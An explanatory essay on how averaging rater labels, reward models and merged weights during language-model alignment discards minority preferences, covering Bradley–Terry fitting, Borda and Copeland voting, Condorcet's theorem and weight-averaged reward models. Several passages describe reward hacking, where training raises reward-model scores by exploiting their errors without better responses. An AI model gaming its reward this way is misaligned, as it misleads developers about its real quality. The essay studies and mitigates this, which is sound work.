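# How averaging over annotators, reward models and merged weights loses information that alignment needs

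## What is averaged when a language model is aligned

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Alignment means making such a model act in line with human intentions, preferences and norms. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can write all of these down in advance, but people are good at recognising an acceptable answer. Developers therefore collect judgments on examples of a model's output and train the model on them. The judgments come from many people, and now also from other models, and at several points developers have to combine many of them into one, usually by averaging. Averaging removes errors that differ from source to source, but it can also remove a preference that only a minority holds or a warning that only one source gave.

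### From ratings to a trained model

The standard method for aligning a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to build InstructGPT at OpenAI, and later methods built on their recipe. They hired about 40 contractors as raters. A rater, or annotator, is a person who labels or compares model outputs, or a model standing in for one. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's responses to the same prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers fitted a reward model to these comparisons. Finally, they trained the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly.

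A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Raters supply choices, though, and not numbers, so the developer needs a formula that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two responses' scores into the probability that a rater prefers one of them:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores. A gap of zero gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1.1 gives 75%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score does not change it. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

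In the last step, the language model is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the usual objective as the average reward minus a penalty, β × KL. The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy would drift towards text that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

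This step can magnify a small majority. Suppose three out of four raters prefer response A to response B, and the policy starts out equally likely to give either. The Bradley–Terry fit sets the reward gap between them at the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. In the idealised solution that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies each response's starting probability by an exponential of its reward. With β at 1, the policy becomes three times as likely to give A as B, which matches the vote. With β at 0.1, the ratio is 3 to the tenth power, or about 59,000 to one, so users will almost never see the response that a quarter of the raters preferred.

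### What a mean keeps and what it drops

Suppose four raters score two responses from 0 to 10. Response A gets 8, 8, 8 and 0. Response B gets 6 from everyone. The mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number. The median is the middle score when the scores are in order, or the mean of the middle two if the number of scores is even. The minimum is the lowest score. A majority vote selects the option that more than half the raters choose.

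| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 8, 8, 8, 0 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| Mean | 6 | 6 |
| Deviations from the mean | +2, +2, +2, −6 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Median | 8 | 6 |
| Minimum | 0 | 6 |
| Majority vote on "is this a 5 or better?" | yes | yes |

By the mean the two responses tie. The median favours A, and so does a head-to-head vote, three to one. The minimum favours B.

Any list of scores can be rebuilt exactly from its mean and each score's deviation from that mean. Response A's scores have a mean of 6 and deviations of +2, +2, +2 and −6. Response B's scores have the same mean, but all four deviations are zero. Averaging discards the deviations, and no later step can recover them from the mean because infinitely many lists share it. The median and minimum lose information too. The median of A would still be 8 if the fourth rater had given a 7 instead of a 0, and the minimum depends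 entirely on one rater, who may have misread the question.

### Four places where many sources become one

Raters' labels are sometimes averaged before any reward model is trained. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) had three to five people mark how strongly they preferred one of two responses. It kept the three marks that agreed best, dropped the rest as outliers, and rounded the mean of the three. If even those three were more than 2 points apart, it discarded the example. Such a procedure would turn scores of 8, 8, 8 and 0 into an 8, because it drops the dissenting score before taking the mean.

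Other developers take a majority vote. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), which calls this the standard practice, modelled the labelling rules of separate demographic groups and compared them with a model of the majority's labels. Most groups had rules that marked as unsafe some samples the majority had labelled safe. A model trained on the majority's labels cannot learn that those groups objected.

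Labels can also be pooled without an explicit averaging step. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most comparisons, so there was usually nothing to average for any one pair. But they fitted one reward model to the labels of all the contractors, who agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. The reward model gives each response one score for everybody, and nobody can tell from that score who disagreed or whether it was always the same people. That information can be recovered only from the original labels. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recounts that the HelpSteer2 dataset at first contained only the mean scores of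 five raters, and that researchers could not study the disagreement until its makers released the individual ratings.

Developers also average the scores that several reward models give the same response, and use the mean as the reward. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) did this in *Judging the Judges* with two judges, language models that grade a response against a list of criteria. On a five-point scale, grades of 5 and 1 average to 3, the same reward as two grades of 3. To tell these cases apart, they divided the gap between the highest and lowest grades by the largest gap the scale allows, which gives 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second.

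They then trained a small model on medical questions and tested it on a medical benchmark. It scored 0.296 when trained with one judge alone, 0.338 with the other, and 0.307 with the plain mean of the two. When the training updates excluded the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed most, it scored 0.347. The gain over the better judge is small, but it came from using the judges' disagreement, which the mean discards.

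Judges may also use their scales differently. If one judge's grades range from 1 to 9 while another's stay between 6 and 7, the first will almost always decide which response has the higher mean. *EvoLM* (2026) compared ways to combine five judges' scores and reports that averaging across differently calibrated judges destroyed the rank order of the responses.

Weights are the numbers inside a network that training adjusts. In the simplest form of weight merging, which Song and Zheng (2026) describe in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, developers average the corresponding weights of several models with identical designs. This works best when the models were all fine-tuned (trained further) from the same starting model, because their internal units then mostly stay in corresponding places. Two networks trained from scratch can compute the same function with their units in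 a different order, so averaging them can mix unrelated units.

If a weight has been raised by 0.8 in one of four models and is unchanged in the other three, it is raised by 0.2 in the merged model. The merged weights do not show which model was changed. Averaging the weights also does not average the models' behaviour, since a quarter of a weight change may produce all, some or none of the new behaviour.

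The kind of deviation depends on where the models came from. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging the last six checkpoints, or saved versions, of a single training run, with more weight on the recent ones. These checkpoints differ largely through random variation in training, and the averaged model was reportedly better than any single checkpoint. Some developers instead train specialist models separately and then merge them, as Lambert notes of Cohere's Command A. The differences between those models include the skills that the developer wants to combine.

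Outputs are the last of the four. In distillation, developers train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. With several teachers, they can pool the probabilities the teachers give each possible next word. Suppose the original model gives a word a probability of 2%, one teacher has learned to give it 40%, and a second teacher still gives it 2%. The arithmetic mean of the two teachers' probabilities is 21%, the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 9%, and the minimum is 2%. The geometric mean and the minimum must then be rescaled so that the probabilities of all possible next words add up to one.

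Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Defense via Consensus* and favour the minimum. Their teachers learned the same task from separately collected datasets, so a habit that only one teacher shows likely comes from a fault in that teacher's data. Averaging dilutes such a habit, while taking the minimum blocks it. The pooled teachers then generate text to train a new student, and this text does not show which teacher favoured which word. Developers can similarly pool several samples from a single model by training on the answer that most of the samples give.

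A model can learn from many teachers without averaging them. *MOPD* (2026), short for multi-teacher on-policy distillation, and *Motif 3* (2026) both send each prompt to one teacher that specialises in its domain. Lambert counts nine specialist models behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind DeepSeek V4, two recent models that use this kind of training. With such routing, only one teacher judges each response, so no disagreement between teachers is lost to averaging.

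### Three kinds of loss

At least three problems can be described as "losing minority views", and they arise in different ways.

One is the strength of a preference, or how strongly a source favors one response over another. Suppose that three of the four raters from the table prefer A to B by 2 points each, and the fourth prefers B by 6. The data record three votes to one, as they would if the fourth rater had only slightly preferred B. Even when raters mark the strength of a preference, developers may discard it. Lambert describes early work that collected answers on an eight-point scale and then reduced them to a binary label for the reward model. This loss comes from recording only which response each rater chose, not from averaging. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to raters' numerical scores recovers the mean score, in which a margin of 6 counts three times as much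 as a margin of 2, whereas a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled choices ranks responses as a voting rule would.

Averaging numerical scores has a different defect. It discards their spread, or how far the sources disagree. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one response worth 2 to everybody and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both have a mean of 2, so a developer who wants to avoid leaving people badly off cannot tell from the means alone that the first response is the one to pick.

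Averaging can also lose behaviour or knowledge that few sources hold, which may not be expressed as a score. For example, one model out of four may have learned to refuse a certain dangerous request, or one rater may know that two drugs are unsafe together. Keeping a measure of spread does not preserve this behaviour or knowledge. The −6 in the deviations of response A shows that somebody objected strongly, but not why they objected or what they knew.

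People still average because deviations are often just error. Halpern and colleagues say the usual methods assume that raters are interchangeable and that their conflicting labels are noisy readings of a single truth. *HelpSteer3-Preference* took wide disagreement as a sign that a task was too subjective or that raters had missed something. Ouyang and colleagues, however, wrote that aligning a model to the average rater's preference may be undesirable where raters disagree, and that developers might want to give a minority group's raters more weight for text that mostly affects that group.

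The fourth rater may have given response A a 0 by clicking the wrong button, in which case the score is meaningless and even the mean gives it too much influence. The rater may simply dislike the style. Or the response may recommend a drug dose that would kill a child, and the fourth rater was the only pharmacist. The four scores are the same in all three cases. When are the deviations that averaging discards noise, and when do they carry information that matters for alignment?

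## The case for averaging: separate errors cancel

Defenders of averaging assume that all the sources measure the same thing, each with some error. If three raters give a response an 8 and a fourth gives it a 0, they reason that the 0 is probably a mistake and that the other three scores should outweigh it. When the assumption holds, statisticians can calculate exactly how much averaging helps.

### How fast the error falls

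Suppose a response has a true quality t, and n raters each report t plus an error of their own. The errors are unbiased, meaning that they average out to zero over many ratings, and independent, so that one rater's error gives no clue to another's. Let s² be the variance of a single rater's error, which is its average squared size. The mean of the n ratings equals t plus the mean of the n errors. Variances of independent errors add up, so the sum of the errors has variance n × s². Dividing a sum by n divides its variance by n², which gives

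variance of the mean = n × s² / n² = s² / n

The typical size of an error is the square root of its variance. If single raters are typically off by 2 points, the mean of four raters is off by 1 point and the mean of sixteen by half a point. Halving the error takes four times as many raters, so a developer who pays per label has reason to stop adding raters early.

The sources need not be equally accurate, but a plain mean works best when their accuracy is similar. If one rater's error has variance s² and another's has 3s², the variance of their mean is (s² + 3s²) / 4, or s², which is no better than the first rater alone. If the second rater's variance is above 3s², the mean is less accurate than the first rater alone.

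Noise does more damage in alignment than in ordinary measurement, because training favours responses with high scores. Suppose a reward model scores 100 equally good responses, and its errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, error adds about 2.5 points to the top score, and training pushes the policy towards that response. If a developer averages four such reward models whose errors are independent of each other, the standard deviation halves and the overestimate drops to about 1.25 points. Errors of this kind allow reward hacking, in which training raises the score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes without improving the responses.

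### Why a majority can beat its members

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the equivalent result for votes in 1785. His jury theorem covers an odd number of voters who choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter picks the correct option with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

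Take five raters who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are:

- exactly three: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- exactly four: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- all five: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The total is about 84%, and eleven such raters would reach 92%. The theorem also implies that adding raters makes the majority less accurate when each rater is more likely to be wrong than right. On a question so misleading that each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of eleven 25%.

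By this arithmetic, majorities can be accurate even when raters often disagree. The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Under Condorcet's conditions, two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73, and p is about 0.84. A majority of three such raters would be right about 93% of the time, and a majority of five about 97%. A defender of averaging can therefore accept the disagreement and still hold that there is a right answer and that pooling will find it.

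### Why averaging weights can work

Averaging the weights of good networks could produce a bad one, because a network's output does not change in proportion to its weights. Averaging scores does not carry this risk, since the mean of several scores is always a sensible score.

Training lowers a network's loss, which measures how badly the network fits the data. The straight line between two trained models consists of the mixtures of their weights, (1 − α) × first + α × second, with α running from 0 to 1. The plain average lies at α = ½. Song and Zheng define the loss barrier as the highest loss on this line minus the loss of the worse model. When the barrier is close to zero, the models have linear mode connectivity, and their average fits the data about as well as the worse model, or better.

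In 2018, as Song and Zheng recount, Garipov and colleagues found that curved paths of low loss connect separately trained networks even where the straight line between them passes through high loss. In 2020, Frankle and colleagues showed that a straight line suffices for models that share their early training, which includes models fine-tuned from the same starting point. A simple bound helps explain why. The loss at the midpoint exceeds the average of the two models' losses by at most L/8 × d², where d is the distance between the two sets of weights and L limits how sharply the loss can curve. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little, so d stays small, and halving d cuts this maximum excess to a quarter.

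The bound limits the harm from averaging but doesn't guarantee a benefit. Averaging helps when two training runs stop on opposite slopes of a valley in the loss, because their midpoint is nearer the bottom than either run. *Trajectory Soup* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a loss that curves like a bowl near its lowest point, and splits a model's expected excess loss into two parts. One depends on how far the runs' average position is from the bottom, and the other on how widely the individual runs scatter around that average. Averaging N independent runs divides the scatter between runs by N, just as averaging n raters divides s² by n, but it doesn't reduce any offset that all the runs share.

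Researchers were averaging weights before this analysis existed. In 2018 Izmailov and colleagues averaged checkpoints from a single training run, and in 2022 Wortsman and colleagues averaged separate runs in *Model soups*. Developers commonly fine-tune a model several times with different settings and keep only the best version. Wortsman and colleagues instead averaged the weights of several versions, and obtained a more accurate model that took no more compute to run than a single version. In one variant, the "greedy soup", they added models one at a time and kept each only if it helped on held-out data.

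### Averaged reward models

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to reward models in *WARM* (weight averaged reward models). They fine-tuned one language model into several reward models on the same set of comparisons. The runs differed in data order and in settings such as the learning rate, and some also began from different checkpoints of the language model. The researchers then averaged the final weights into a single reward model and used it to train a policy.

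They argue that averaging weights does more than approximate an average of the models' scores. Each reward model learns features of a text that help it predict the labels. Features that reflect real quality should appear in most runs, while those that only help a model memorise a mislabelled example should appear in few, because each run memorises such examples in its own way. In a simplified two-layer network, suppose each run learns a given feature with probability p. If the scores of many such models are averaged, the feature counts in proportion to p. If their weights are averaged, it counts in proportion to p². This is because averaging each layer separately multiplies the fraction of models whose first layer detects the feature by the fraction whose final layer uses it, and both fractions are p. A feature found in 90% of runs therefore outweighs one found in 10% by nine to one when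 scores are averaged, and by 81 to one when weights are averaged.

The same calculation applies when the rare feature is correct. If one run in ten learns to recognise a real but unusual danger, averaging the weights shrinks that ability by the same factor as it would a memorised error. The argument favours averaging to the extent that the features that only a few runs learn are noise.

To test this argument, Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the labels in their training data, trained pairs of reward models on the result, and compared averaging the weights with averaging the scores. Weight averaging reproduced far fewer of the swapped labels than score averaging did. It was slightly worse on training examples with correct labels, about equal or better on new examples of the same kind, and better on summaries written by other models. The argument predicts this pattern, though the gain on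 other models' summaries was only about a percentage point or less.

In a test on summarising online posts, a policy trained with the average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with the best single reward model. Using a larger reward model as a check, the researchers also found that reward hacking set in later as they averaged more models. Going from six to ten delayed it further but did not raise the peak reward, possibly because the four extra models were individually less accurate.

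The judge behind the 79.4% was PaLM-L, a language model that had also supplied the training labels, so the figure measures how well the policy matched that model's preferences rather than people's. It also compares six reward models with one. A fairer test of averaging weights against averaging scores uses the same reward models for both. The researchers ran that test with only two reward models, to limit compute, and averaging the weights did better than averaging the scores.

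Fu and Xue (2025) later used WARM as a baseline in *UMM-RM*, which tested another form of averaging with a small language model. They trained a reward model containing eight specialised sub-networks, then merged these into one by a weighted average, with the weights fitted to data. With four or six of the sub-networks active during training, the merged model resisted reward hacking better than both WARM and the mean score of four separate reward models.

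### What developers average now

Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists weight-averaged reward models, trained on human feedback, among the rewards used in reinforcement learning. It cites the WARM paper and gives no further reasons for averaging. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar approach to post-training but does not mention averaged reward models, so it is unclear whether Google still uses them.

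*Command A* (2025), from Cohere, describes averaging at nearly every stage. For preferences about using software tools, the developers took a majority vote of at least three annotators. They used an ensemble of reward models to relabel about 4 million lower-quality comparisons, then trained a new reward model on them. They also merged weights. Averaging checkpoints from one run smooths out training noise. Averaging runs that differ only in their random seed reduces the influence of chance, and the coding team found that merging its best two or three runs always gave a better starting point for further training. The multilingual team saw a slight gain from the same technique after supervised fine-tuning and none after preference tuning.

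Cohere did its largest merges for organisational reasons. It trained six specialist models, in code, safety, mathematics, multilingual work, long documents and answering from retrieved sources, and merged them. It then trained six more from the merged model by reinforcement learning, and merged those. The models differed in their skills, so the s²/n result gives no reason to expect a gain from averaging them. But merging let separate teams work in parallel, each with its own data and methods, and let the developers rebalance the final model by changing the merging weights, without retraining. They chose those weights by hand and by search, guided by about 500 measures, and added a final round of training partly to repair flaws that merging had introduced.

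More recent reports mostly concern runs that resemble one another, where the argument from cancelling errors applies. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists merging as a routine step that followed fine-tuning at four learning rates. *Limite 1B* (2026) reports training three versions from one checkpoint, varying the data order and the learning rate, and finding that their plain average beat all three on a mathematics test. Huang and colleagues, at Ant Group, split a training budget among several shorter runs instead of extending one. The averaged model did better than the best average from a single run on the same budget, and it kept its lead after further fine-tuning. They included a run only if its training loss was within 1% of the baseline's.

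Results from *Athanor* (2026), a system in which AI agents carry out post-training research, suggest why such screening matters. One agent averaged two models that each scored about 57 on the development tests, and the merged model scored almost 60. Averaging a strong model with weaker ones did not help. This fits the calculation for two unequal raters, but one agent's trials are weak evidence for a general rule.

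*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) averaged late checkpoints to reduce noise and saw small improvements in German, but still kept a single checkpoint as its main model. Together, these reports show that averaging similar checkpoints is now routine and that the gains are usually modest. They offer much less evidence that averaged reward models are still common.

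### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Averaging weights takes less memory and compute than averaging scores. Averaging the weights of ten reward models produces one model of the original size, whereas averaging their scores requires storing all ten and running each of them on every response generated during training.

A single model also gives the developer one standard of behaviour to write down, test and answer for. If one score has to serve everybody, there is a case for the mean even when raters truly disagree, because it has the smallest average squared distance from their individual scores. For ratings of 8, 8, 8 and 0, the average squared distance is 12 from the mean of 6 and 16 from the median of 8. The strength of this argument depends on how well squared distance measures what people lose.

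Pooling also limits the harm one bad rater can do. If someone who answers at random replaces one of the five raters who are right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time, while a label from one randomly chosen member of the panel is right 66% of the time. If the replacement deliberately answers wrongly every time, the vote is right 65% of the time and the single label 56%. In both cases the vote is less accurate than it was with the original panel, but still more accurate than a single rater's label.

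### What the argument assumes

Merging weights requires compatible models. Developers can check compatibility by merging the models and testing the result, and these tests do find failures. Song and Zheng cite evidence that loss rises along the straight line between two models' weights when the models rely on fundamentally different features. At Cohere, small inconsistencies in style or formatting between specialist models were enough for one to degrade another's performance. The developers therefore gave each specialist some training data from the other domains. They concluded that consistency between specialists mattered more than maximizing each one's performance.

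Every form of averaging discussed here also relies on independent errors. If n sources share a bias b and also have independent errors of typical size s, the average squared error of their mean is b² + s²/n. With b = 1 and s = 2, this is 2 for four sources and 1.04 for a hundred, and it never falls below 1 however many sources are added. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if each reward model mainly rewards long summaries, their average will too. How far real reward models share their errors has to be measured by experiment.

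The assumption of a common target is harder to test, because we can't tell from agreement rates whether it holds. Raters who are each right 84% of the time agree on 73% of comparisons. They would also agree on 73% if nobody made mistakes but, on each question, 84% of people preferred one response and 16% preferred the other. By the same arithmetic as before, a majority of five would then choose the larger group's response about 97% of the time, but this figure would be the probability that the smaller group is outvoted, not a measure of accuracy.

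## The case that pooled ratings are a vote that ignores how much people care

When raters disagree because they want different things, fitting one reward model to their pooled choices amounts to holding an election among the responses. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine individual preferences into one decision, compares the rules for such elections. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers who fit a Bradley–Terry model are using one of these rules, even when they intend to stay neutral about how to weigh people's preferences.

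### The voting rule inside a reward model

The rule is the Borda count, which scores each response by its average win rate, or the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. When every voter ranks all three of three options, awarding 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and 0 for each last ranks the options in the same order.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda scores, whatever hidden context affected the raters' choices. That context may be a rater's income, a lapse of judgment, or the question the rater was answering. In one Anthropic dataset, for example, some raters picked the more helpful of two responses and others picked the less harmful one. A reward model trained on all of it receives no indication of which question each rater was answering.

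The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score. Its proof, which Halpern and colleagues set out in a few lines, looks at what happens at the point where training stops. Let P(y, z) be the share of raters who prefer response y to response z, let r(y) be the learned score of y, and let σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), so that σ(r(y) − r(z)) is the win rate the model predicts for y against z. Suppose raters compare every pair equally often. Each pair then adds this much to the training loss:

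−P(y, z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(z, y) × log σ(r(z) − r(y))

The derivative of this term with respect to r(y) is σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z), which is the predicted win rate minus the actual one. At the minimum of the loss, these derivatives sum to zero over all responses z, so the average predicted win rate of y equals its average actual win rate, which is its Borda score.

Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z, which is the average win rate the model predicts for a response with score t. This function is the same for every response and rises with t. If we count y against itself as a tie, the Borda score of y equals f(r(y)), so a response with a higher Borda score must also have a higher learned score.

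The proof does not require raters to follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo found its central identity in 1929, in work on scoring tournaments, but he and several later authors assumed that the formula described the data. Training produces scores that rank the responses in the order of a vote even when the formula is wrong, but those scores estimate how good the responses are only when it is right.

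Siththaranjan and colleagues checked this on simulated comparisons between options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its number to everyone. An option above 0.8 was worth twice its number to half the raters and nothing to the other half, so its mean value still equaled its number. A ranking by mean value would put these divisive options at the top. The learned scores instead followed the Borda count, which places the divisive options level with options worth about 0.35 to 0.45.

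### How a majority's favourite can lose

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people and three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green.

| | Two people | Three people | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1st | 2nd | 2×2 + 3×1 = 7 |
| Blue | 3rd | 1st | 2×0 + 3×2 = 6 |
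| Green | 2nd | 3rd | 2×1 + 3×0 = 2 |

Blue is the first choice of three people out of five and beats each of the other colours in a head-to-head vote, but red wins the Borda count. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes scores red about 0.31 above blue and green about 1.24 below blue. It predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do, and that 82% prefer red to green, when all of them do. The two errors cancel in red's average win rate, and minimising the loss only requires the predicted average win rates to match the actual ones.

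Further training can then amplify this small mistake. If the policy starts out equally likely to answer red or blue and the penalty β for moving away from that starting point is 0.1, the idealised solution makes red about 21 times as likely as blue.

Green is nobody's first choice, but including it changes the result. Without it, blue beats red by three votes to two. Red comes first if green makes up more than a fifth of the responses sampled for comparison, and blue comes first if it makes up less. Developers rarely control this share closely, because the responses they compare are usually samples from a language model, which may express one answer in many slightly different wordings. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Procaccia and colleagues that adding such near-copies can change the scores of other responses. They also report a remedy that gives less weight to responses that are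 similar to many others.

The rule also rewards tactical answers. If the three people who favour blue falsely place red last, the totals become 6 for blue, 5 for green and 4 for red, and blue wins.

Taking a majority vote on each pair before training the reward model changes the voting rule. Every win rate becomes 0 or 1, so the model ranks responses by how many head-to-head votes they win, which is Copeland's rule. Blue then wins two contests, red one and green none. Halpern and colleagues note that developers commonly take this step to remove noise, but it also changes which response wins.

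When only one person labels each pair, the recorded win rates are all 0 or 1, so the Borda and Copeland rankings coincide. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that preference training in this case always respects the majority, but the majority for each pair is the one person who labeled it. Neither ranking is therefore strong evidence of what most people would have chosen.

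### Where strength of preference disappears

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a company that trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of students lose 1 unit of utility when the assistant shows them this information, because it wastes a little of their time, and that 20% gain 10 units, because it helps them pay for college. The mean effect is

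0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2

Including the information makes students better off on average, but an answer that includes it loses 80 to 20 to one that leaves it out, so the reward model scores it about 1.4 lower. That gap would be the same whether the low-income students gained a thousand units or a hundredth of one.

Copeland's rule does not help here, because if the developer takes a majority vote first, the training data show a unanimous preference for leaving the information out. With β at 1, and a policy that starts out equally likely to give either answer, training on the pooled votes would still leave the information in a fifth of the answers, while training on the majority's label would remove it almost entirely. A remedy that satisfies someone who objects to the colours example because majorities should win can therefore make the grant example worse for someone who thinks they should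 sometimes lose.

The harm in the grant example comes from averaging ranks instead of utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda score is the mean, over people, of how highly each person ranks a response among the available ones, expressed as a fraction. The score therefore converts each person's utilities to ranks before averaging them. Averaging the students' true utilities, which gives +1.2, would have kept the strength of their preferences and favoured showing the information.

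With three or more options, ranks can mislead even when the majority and the mean agree on every pair. In another of their examples, response A is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest, response B is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and response C is worth 2 to everyone. The means are 6, 2.8 and 2, and majorities give the same order, preferring A to B, A to C, and B to C. But B beats C by 90 to 10, while A beats both B and C by only 60 to 40. The Borda scores are 0.57 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.33 for C, so the reward model ranks B first.

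Mean utility also has problems. It requires a common scale on which one person's 10 equals another's, and raters who know that a developer will average their scores have a reason to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A vote limits how much any one person can move the result, which protects against malicious or confused raters but does harm when it limits the person who needs the grant.

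### Why more comparisons cannot settle it

In general, no method can work out the mean utility from the votes alone, even with unlimited data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two imaginary populations that choose between responses A and B. A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so its mean is +1. In the second, B is worth 1 to half the people and −3 to the other half, so its mean is −1. Both populations split 50–50 between A and B. Any method that uses only the votes must therefore estimate the same mean for both populations, and it will be wrong for at least one of them.

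The example assumes that people always pick the response they value more. Real raters become less consistent the less they care, to the point of choosing almost at random, so their choices carry some information about how much they care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this helps. They let each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and assumed that a person prefers A to B with probability σ(k × (u(A) − u(B))), where u is that person's utility and k sets how consistently people choose. They measured a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that the method obtains. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 5 means that the method may obtain only a fifth of what was possible.

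They found that if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k / 2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

which is close to k/2 when k is large. The following case, which uses their construction with k = 10, shows why. About 4.8% of people get a utility of 1 from one special response and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets 0.01 from each of the ordinary responses and nothing from the special one. The small group chooses the special response almost every time. The large group chooses against it only slightly more often than chance, because its members hardly care. The two effects cancel, and every pair of responses ties at 50%. The special response has an average utility of about 0.048, five times that of any other, but no method can find it from these comparisons except by luck.

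Standard preference training uses the Borda count when nothing holds the policy near its starting point. Gölz and colleagues prove that the Borda count's distortion is at most the square of this floor. For large k, the distortion is also at least about k, or twice the floor. The upper bound is a square because the proof replaces the curve σ with straight lines above and below it, and the difference in their slopes enters the bound twice, once for the Borda winner and once for the best response.

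How serious this is depends heavily on k. With k at 1, people pick even the best possible response over a worthless one only 73% of the time, and Borda's distortion is at most about 1.17. With k at 10, the bound rises to 25. The guarantee gets worse because a higher k means more consistent raters, and a perfectly consistent rater's choices don't show how strong their preferences are. Nash learning from human feedback, another training method, reaches the floor on distortion.

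The guarantee for standard training is much weaker when developers limit how far the policy may move, as they normally do. Gölz and colleagues consider three responses, again with k at 10. One user in 5,000 gets a utility of 1 from response B and nothing from the others. Everyone else gets 0.1 from A, nothing from B, and 1 from C. Nearly all the comparisons in the data include C, which beats both A and B almost every time. B wins slightly more often against C than A does, because its few supporters almost always choose it, and so it receives a higher reward than A. If the starting policy almost never produces C, training cannot shift much probability there and mostly shifts it from A to B, although A's average utility is about 500 times as high.

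Here a tiny minority prevails over nearly everyone else, so the rule does not always favour the majority. The construction relies on a large mismatch between the responses that raters compared and those the starting policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get when the two match. Researchers also disagree about the overall conclusion. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Oko and colleagues that revisits these results under the subtitle "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

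These results are all worst cases, and none measures how much utility a deployed model has lost. They also depend on people wanting different things. Gölz and colleagues note that if everyone had the same utilities, enough comparisons would reveal the best response. But comparisons can mislead even when nobody disagrees. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) treat a user's queries as the voters and the model's learned strategies as the candidates. If a model cannot identify in advance which strategy suits a query, it must use one that does well across many queries. They prove that even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, any training method can fall short of the best achievable result by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies. They expect such training to suppress behaviours such as backtracking, in which a model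 rechecks its reasoning. Much like the grant information, backtracking is a large help in some cases, the hard problems, and a small nuisance in others, the easy ones.

### When training reverses a unanimous preference

So far we have assumed that the reward model can give every response its own score. The Borda count then always respects unanimity. If everyone prefers A to B, then anyone who prefers B to some third response also prefers A to it, so A's average win rate is higher. But real reward models compute scores from features of the text, so changing the weight of one feature changes the scores of many responses at once.

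Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied linear reward models in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. These models multiply each feature of a response by a weight and add up the results. For the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad family of similar ones, they constructed cases that violate unanimity: every rater prefers one response, but the trained model gives the other a higher score. They also proved that taking majority votes first does not solve the problem, because any linear rule based only on majority preferences must sometimes violate unanimity.

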